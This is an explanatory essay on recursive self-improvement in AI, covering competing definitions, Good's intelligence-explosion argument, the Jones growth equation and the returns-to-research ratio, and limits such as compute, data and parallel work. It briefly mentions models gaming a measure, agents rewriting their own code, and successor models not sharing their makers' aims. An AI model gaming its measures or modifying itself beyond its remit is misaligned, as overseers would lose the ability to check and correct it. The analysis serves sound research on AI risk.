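# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how its onset would show, and what it means for containment

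## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. People may do nearly all of the work, some of it, or none. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could take part in its own design. In 2026, AI systems write code, run experiments and search for better algorithms inside the companies that build them. Some writers apply the term to any help that AI gives to AI research, while others apply it only to a system that builds its successor without people. Claims that are true under one definition are often false under the other.

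### How developers make a frontier model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Work on one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better mix of training data. Researchers test these on small models first, since a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea. The next stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

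Post-training makes this text predictor useful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. Finally, testers assess the model's ability and safety, and their findings inform the next round of ideas.

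All of this needs compute, meaning hardware and the processing it supplies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, distinguishes compute for training, for experiments and for running finished models, including models that do research. A shortage of any of these, or of good data, could hold up progress.

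*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its situation, takes an action such as running some code, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not yet an agent. The paper uses "harness" to mean everything around the model that makes this loop possible, including instructions, tools and memory. The harness consists of ordinary text and code, which both a person and the agent itself can read and edit.

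AI's role in this work has grown in stages. Early examples in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) include researchers using AI in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the change inside the company, which makes the Claude models. At first, staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Claude could match or beat a skilled person at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, and people still did that.

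### From Good's machine to the laboratory

The founding argument comes from Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

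The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weak. A machine that can design a better machine makes one step possible, but as Ord observes, an explosion needs that step to repeat, with each machine better than the last at design as well as at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues object that the gains may shrink with each repeat because ideas get harder to find, or that the loop may stall for lack of some other input. J. Storrs Hall made a related point in 2007, starting from a less capable machine. If people can build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another equal to itself, but this doesn't imply that either could improve without limit.

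The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, with spreading it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already writing about "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), this differed from ordinary learning because the system would increase its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. Around the same time, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for most changes to a real AI system, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

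*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the narrow sense with an AI that is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, except that the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, so if it succeeds, it can install the new one and think with it. The AI is then both the designer and the system being redesigned. Yudkowsky argues that this differs in kind from humanity inventing farming, which supported more inventors but did not change the human brain.

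Recursive self-improvement can be expressed mathematically by replacing y = f(t), where progress y depends only on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond that pays $10 in interest a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, which is linear growth, whereas an owner who reinvests it gets compound growth. Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, and he expected many recursive systems to soon stop improving. For example, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form machines can run) may optimise its own code, become perhaps 50% faster, and never improve again.

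The term is now used more loosely, and mostly about companies. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark soon afterwards distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor-builder, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), noting how much OpenAI had begun to write about the subject, described it as AI systems helping to train their successors. Ord uses a still broader definition that includes cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

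A laboratory of this kind runs in a loop, as Yudkowsky's program does, but the two have little else in common. The program can use an improvement as soon as it has written it, whereas the laboratory has to train a new model, so its generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes) is far longer. Today's models improve other models much as human researchers do, by adjusting data and training methods and looking at test scores. They have no special insight into their own weights. The new model is also a different system with different weights, and it may not share the aims of the model that helped to make it.

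The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the laboratory version "easy" and the self-modifying version "hard". It claims that the hard version carries no danger of misalignment (aims that the developers did not intend) because the system keeps its goals while it changes. That is true only because the post defines the hard version that way, and a real edit could damage the goals. One commenter also doubted that the two versions are separate, since an agent that writes most of the code for its next version falls somewhere between them.

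### Four notions that share a name

Cunningham and colleagues deal with the confusion by setting the contested term aside and defining four narrower ones.

| Notion | Definition, after Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | How strong the effect is |
| Automatable AI research | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether anyone replaces the researchers |
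| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How long the speed-up lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | At what point reality departs from the model |

Progress can slow down even when every model helps to make a better one. Suppose that each gain in capability is half the size of the gain before: 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Every model is better than the last, but none ever becomes one and a half times as capable as the first. If the gains are shrinking because good ideas are running out, full automation would not stop the decline. That is why Cunningham and colleagues criticise writers who treat automated AI research as sufficient for acceleration.

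Acceleration does not require full automation, because the definition only requires human labour to stay constant. A laboratory with a thousand researchers could meet it if, with the same people and no more chips, it made faster progress every year because its AI kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues derive a numerical condition for this, which depends on how strongly each gain contributes to the next. The onset is the point at which the feedback becomes strong enough to meet that condition, and it could pass without anyone noticing.

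Their definition of an intelligence explosion is stricter than most. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; modellers expect their equations to stop fitting before that. Other authors in Cunningham's list mean something that could actually happen, such as several years of AI progress in one year. In this looser sense, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less.

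### Four hard cases

Engineers design computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of such feedback by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. He imagined giving Intel's engineers of 2008 either only computers from 1998 or sealed boxes as powerful as 2018 machines. He guessed that the usual eighteen months for a doubling would become nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the faster ones, which would mean the feedback was weak. In the comments, a reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that chip design relies heavily on simulation and that computers from ten years ahead might make a design cycle hundreds of times faster. The reader acknowledged that manufacturing methods, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip, depend on physical experiments, and that much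 of that work would not go faster.

So Yudkowsky probably underrated the loop. But a stronger loop still falls short of self-sustaining acceleration because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, steady growth in semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The same test can be applied to AI laboratories by asking how much the pace would change if staff lost their models or had next year's models now.

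A model that revises its own answer is an easier case. It drafts, criticises the draft and writes another, but its weights stay the same, so the gain disappears when the session ends. The gain may also be small. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mostly improved fluency and style, and improved accuracy less reliably. Revision becomes a loop between generations only if a developer trains a model on the better answers.

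An agent that rewrites its own tools comes closer to recursive self-improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's demand for proof with test results. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the altered agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%, and the score on a second coding test had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

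Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent, never updated, made all the modifications, and it did worse. So the improved agents were better at making improvements, which is recursion in a fairly literal sense. But the agents rewrote only their harness, while the language model inside and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. The design also assumes that a better coder is a better self-improver. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Anthropic reports that new models went from low single digits to near the ceiling of SWE-bench in two years, which suggests that most of the available gain lay in the language model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change.

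The last case is a company whose model writes most of the code while people choose the goals. Anthropic is an example, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. This is recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's own. Under Clark's prosaic version, it depends on whether the speed-up compounds. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, there is clearly a feedback loop but not yet automatable research. We can't tell from Claude's share of the code whether the acceleration sustains itself, because typing code may never have been what limited progress.

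Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, is sceptical of this case (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Yang said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and still have to check the results. An AI that cannot tell whether its new version is better or worse may stop after the first cycle.

### Fixed and movable standards

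Chen and colleagues focus on the same difficulty in their survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They sort the papers by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcome, or the system alone. They mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In the first, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In the second, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, and no external evaluator keeps the standard fixed.

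Nearly all the papers fall on the bounded side, most often with people auditing the outcome. The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs there too, despite being described as open-ended, because its benchmarks and search procedure never change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make their modification procedure editable, which brings them closer to the other side. It is hard to judge how little work is on that side, because only one person checked the survey's sorting of papers and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish only some of it.

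Whether a system is measured against fixed tests or revises its own standards does not determine whether its progress fades or sustains itself. A laboratory's progress on fixed tests could accelerate for years, as long as the tests were hard enough for scores to keep rising. An open-ended system could rewrite its standards repeatedly without becoming more capable, since it can always choose standards it already meets.

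### Whose self?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the term refers to, and one objection behind the question is that the loop has limits. Training with automatic checks makes models better at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, but this does not mean they improve at everything else their own development requires. Many copies of one model also share the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to the howl of a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. A laboratory could answer this objection with evidence that its models also get better at choosing research problems.

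The other objection is to the word "self", and Salvaggio has a point. When one Claude model helps to build the next, it improves a successor rather than itself. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for both self-editing and successor-building. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration without a "self", but they still have to decide which inputs count as outside ones. Their baseline model holds compute fixed, whereas in an extended model the economic output that AI makes possible pays for more compute, which brings chips inside the loop. The same laboratory could therefore reach self-sustaining acceleration if chips are counted as part of the loop, but fall short if they are not.

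## When the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on its own depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Good's 1965 argument includes only the first effect. Economists have an equation that includes both, and several groups have recently tried to estimate its parameters.

### Good's inference, premise by premise

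Good argues in one sentence that a single machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The full argument needs five premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

1. *Some machine will far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.* Good makes this true by definition, but a definition can't show that such a machine will ever exist. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out, AI could become superhuman in some fields of research and not in others.
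2. *Designing machines is an intellectual activity.* Much of it is. But developing a frontier model also means running experiments on scarce chips and waiting for results, and cleverness alone supplies neither the chips nor the time.
3. *The machine can therefore design a better machine than itself.* People designed it, and it is better at design than they are, so its best design should beat theirs. The weak point is that Good compares the machine with individuals, whereas thousands of people contribute to a frontier model. A machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together.
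4. *The better machine is also better at design.* It might only be better at something else. If a new model writes cleaner code but is no better at choosing experiments, the chain could end there.
5. *Improvements do not become too hard to find.* Good never states this premise, and without it the explosion doesn't follow.

A fairly good answer to the objection about teams is that a developer can run many copies of one system. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens per task on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or from 2 million to 200 million if the token count per task is wrong by a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing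 power to run than current systems do, and it leaves out the chips that these AI researchers would need for their experiments.

The growing difficulty of finding improvements is harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and their returns shrank much faster than the returns to human labour. The experiment measured the effect of spending more on an existing agent, so it doesn't show how much a better successor would have found.

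A made-up example shows why the last premise matters. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the one before, and each new machine works one and a half times as fast as its predecessor, then a first step of 12 months is followed by steps of 16, about 21 and about 28 months. Every machine is a better designer than the last, as Good supposed, but progress keeps slowing down. If each machine instead works three times as fast as its predecessor, the steps take 12 months, 8 months, then a little over 5, and progress accelerates.

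### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995, in a theory of economic growth in which ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software. It should cover both efficiency (doing the same task with less computing) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems couldn't do), although nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.
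- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A improves.
- **E** is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good they are.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour adds. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected a lower value, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the next 10% improvement is as easy as the last one. The higher β is, the faster the difficulty grows.

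The equation is easier to read as a percentage growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

Adding research labour raises the growth rate of software quality, but the rate falls as progress accumulates. With β = 1 and a fixed staff, it halves each time software quality doubles. To hold the rate steady, a company has to keep adding research labour, and a higher steady rate requires adding it faster.

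A fixed uplift therefore wears off. If an AI tool triples everyone's research output and then never improves, progress speeds up for a while, then drifts back towards its old pace as the easier discoveries run out. Cotra (2026) makes this point about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company's human workforce is growing at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain a faster pace of progress.

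Now suppose that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues set labour proportional to software quality, E = kA, where k is a constant. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, this is straightforward, since doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If A measures how efficiently developers can train AI systems, then doubling it gives them a more capable system instead of more copies. The equation still works if the gain in capability is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives:

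(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A. If λ is greater than β, the rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is steady and exponential. If λ is smaller, the software goes on improving but more and more slowly. The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > β, which researchers usually write as a ratio:

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio is the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once.

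Here r means λ/β, while Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

The condition covers only what happens after automation. If a company replaced a few thousand researchers with the equivalent of millions, E would jump and progress would speed up at once, whatever the value of r. If r were below 1, the speed-up would then fade, though a great deal could happen before it did.

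With r above 1, the equation also has A reaching infinity at a finite date, which is impossible. Ord attributes this to representing the feedback as a power of A. If dA/dt were A · log(A) instead, A would outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at any date. That could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of its colleagues grew. So the impossible endpoint isn't a good reason to reject the acceleration before it.

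### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

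Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, an estimate of how quickly software advances alone now double the efficiency of training. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total, after which progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

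The 17 months start when AI has taken over all the research, so the example isn't a forecast of when the tenfold pace would arrive. It also starts from today's pace, leaving out the sudden speedup from a much larger workforce, and assumes that shortages of compute or data never slow progress.

The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles about every 7.6 months. Starting from that rate, progress takes about 29 months to reach the tenfold pace.

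The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Ho and Whitfill say they cannot reliably estimate λ and β separately from their data, and they only hope that the ratio is about right. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, since it would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, despite duplicated work. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months.

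The equation is also least believable at the end of the example. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into less than 19 months, at which point the model breaks down. The tenfold pace arrives within two months of that date, and the example's last doubling is shorter than many training runs. The early part of the calculation is still informative. After four doublings, or about a year, progress would be nearly three times as fast as at the start.

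### How good are the estimates of r?

In their analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how much research went into a field with how much progress came out. They measured research by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For progress, they used earlier estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. These estimates gave only one average growth rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that the rate had been constant.

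The central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is very large. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the model and data) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the one before, even with AI doing all the research.

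Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Many language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore used OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead. They estimated continuous growth rates of 0.85 a year for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software efficiency, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight and staff the rest. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method is also incomplete, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on.

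The true value may be lower than the central estimates for several reasons. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, new ideas might bring smaller gains than they did in the past.

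Ho and Whitfill make a cruder adjustment. If the number of researchers grows while the compute for their experiments stays the same, only the part of research that depends on labour grows. In a simple model where that part is one-third, every estimate of r is divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes about 0.4 to 0.6, well short of self-sustaining acceleration. Whether compute limits research this much is a separate dispute, but the answer could matter more than all the other uncertainties about r.

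Other considerations suggest a higher value. Most estimates cover pretraining but not advances in post-training or in the tools around a model. Academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth in research inputs that produced the same progress. The equation also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues object that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, gains in capability would add more research labour than the equation allows.

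r may also mean something different after automation. The estimates measure gains in training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how much computing power AI needs to run, and nobody knows whether research yields similar returns there. Jones's equation was meant for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years is a big extrapolation, particularly because the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

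I think the historical data make self-sustaining acceleration plausible after full automation, but they can't show that it would happen.

### Before full automation: the 15% threshold

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version that works at any level of automation, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms is greater than 1:

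(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is again λ/β, except that research effort here includes compute as well as labour. The other two terms describe the rest of the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI adds to research effort. Chan and colleagues in effect set the product of these two terms to 1 by assuming that E = kA, while Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the terms.

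Only capabilities that help to find better algorithms count towards this condition. AI's ability to optimise code could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while its usefulness in the wider economy grew much more slowly. The condition also assumes that compute stays fixed, as in the baseline model.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Data on past models suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching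 to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Going from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points means about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the uplift would have been about ninefold.

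Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster staff don't speed up the parts of research that depend on compute. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect each further point to have a larger effect than the last.

The 9% figure makes the threshold look more certain than it is. The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table varies the estimate and keeps their other numbers the same.

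| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration leaves out this use of compute because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

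The calibration also predates METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, it found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra also cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold uplift. If uplift did triple after April, the gain per point since then would exceed 15% as long as the models had gained fewer than about eight points on the index. But the uplift figures are still self-reports, and the doubled pace doesn't show whether the feedback can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing.

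## What could slow or stop the loop

The growth equation doesn't account for limits on chips, training data, calendar time or the number of researchers who can work at once. Any of these limits could hold back progress even if r is above 1.

### Compute for experiments

An automated workforce could produce far more ideas than anyone has the chips to test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiments. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for fewer experiments with more thought, for example by choosing better what to test. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. For example, if compute and labour have equal weight, σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research output.

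*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate of 2.58 implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. If so, a chip shortage would not prevent an explosion, and the condition for one would still be r > 1.

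The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed one assumption. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can run, and each one takes more compute as frontier runs grow. Better algorithms don't increase that number, because they raise the effective compute of experiments and frontier runs equally. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

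Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

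The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, one such improvement wouldn't be enough. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the same chips produced more and more useful experiments.

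### Data and slow feedback

Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to keep AI improving even at its present pace. Developers increasingly rely on synthetic data and on problems that a program can check. This works well for mathematics and code, but in biology the feedback may have to come from experiments that are slow, noisy or expensive. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar problem with self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which learn from failures in real use. Developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

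Slow feedback of this kind limits what AI can do in the world more than it limits AI research, which happens mostly on computers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

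One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that someone still has to define what counts as better. Much of the difficulty is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is reasonable for general ability but less convincing for choosing research problems, where the result of a good decision may take months to appear.

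### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If people must do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people must do 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% a hundred times faster. The whole job then goes about 9.2 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 10 times faster. If the human share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times.

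*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI: it gets more research out of the same compute, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, h. If that share shrinks too slowly, progress stalls. Combining Amdahl's law with the growth equation gives a rough threshold. Once AI's part of the work takes almost no time, research effort is proportional to 1/h, so progress accelerates only if h falls by more than 1/r percent for each 1% improvement in software. With r at 1.5, every doubling of software quality would have to cut the human share by more than about 37%, for example from 10% to below about 6.3%.

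Nobody has measured this rate. Chan and colleagues note that there is little evidence even about which tasks will stay hard to automate. Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic, because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. A lab short of human judgement could reorganise its work, perhaps by testing a hundred mediocre ideas instead of asking an expert to pick the best one, though this would need more compute.

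### Limits on parallel work

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. With λ at 0.5, a workforce a million times larger makes progress a thousand times faster, and another millionfold increase does the same. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

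AI research has similar constraints. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. A million AI researchers also need a million useful tasks and have to learn from each other's results. Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining such work "parallelization technology". If this technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

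Copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Limits on how much extra copies help matter less if each AI researcher becomes more capable, because the same number of researchers can achieve more. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

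### Training runs and generation time

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. This could slow the loop, because each model has to finish training before it can help build the next. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. How far either method can go is unclear.

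Ord shows that this generation time determines whether growth can head towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. Growth can be extremely fast without one, as Ord's alternative to the standard equation illustrates:

dA/dt = A · log A

Let u stand for the natural logarithm of A. The rate of change of u is (1/A) · dA/dt, which equals log A, so du/dt = u. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and A itself grows as

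A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting value. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after equal intervals. An exponential would multiply by the same factor each time, so this growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Yet A is still finite at every date.

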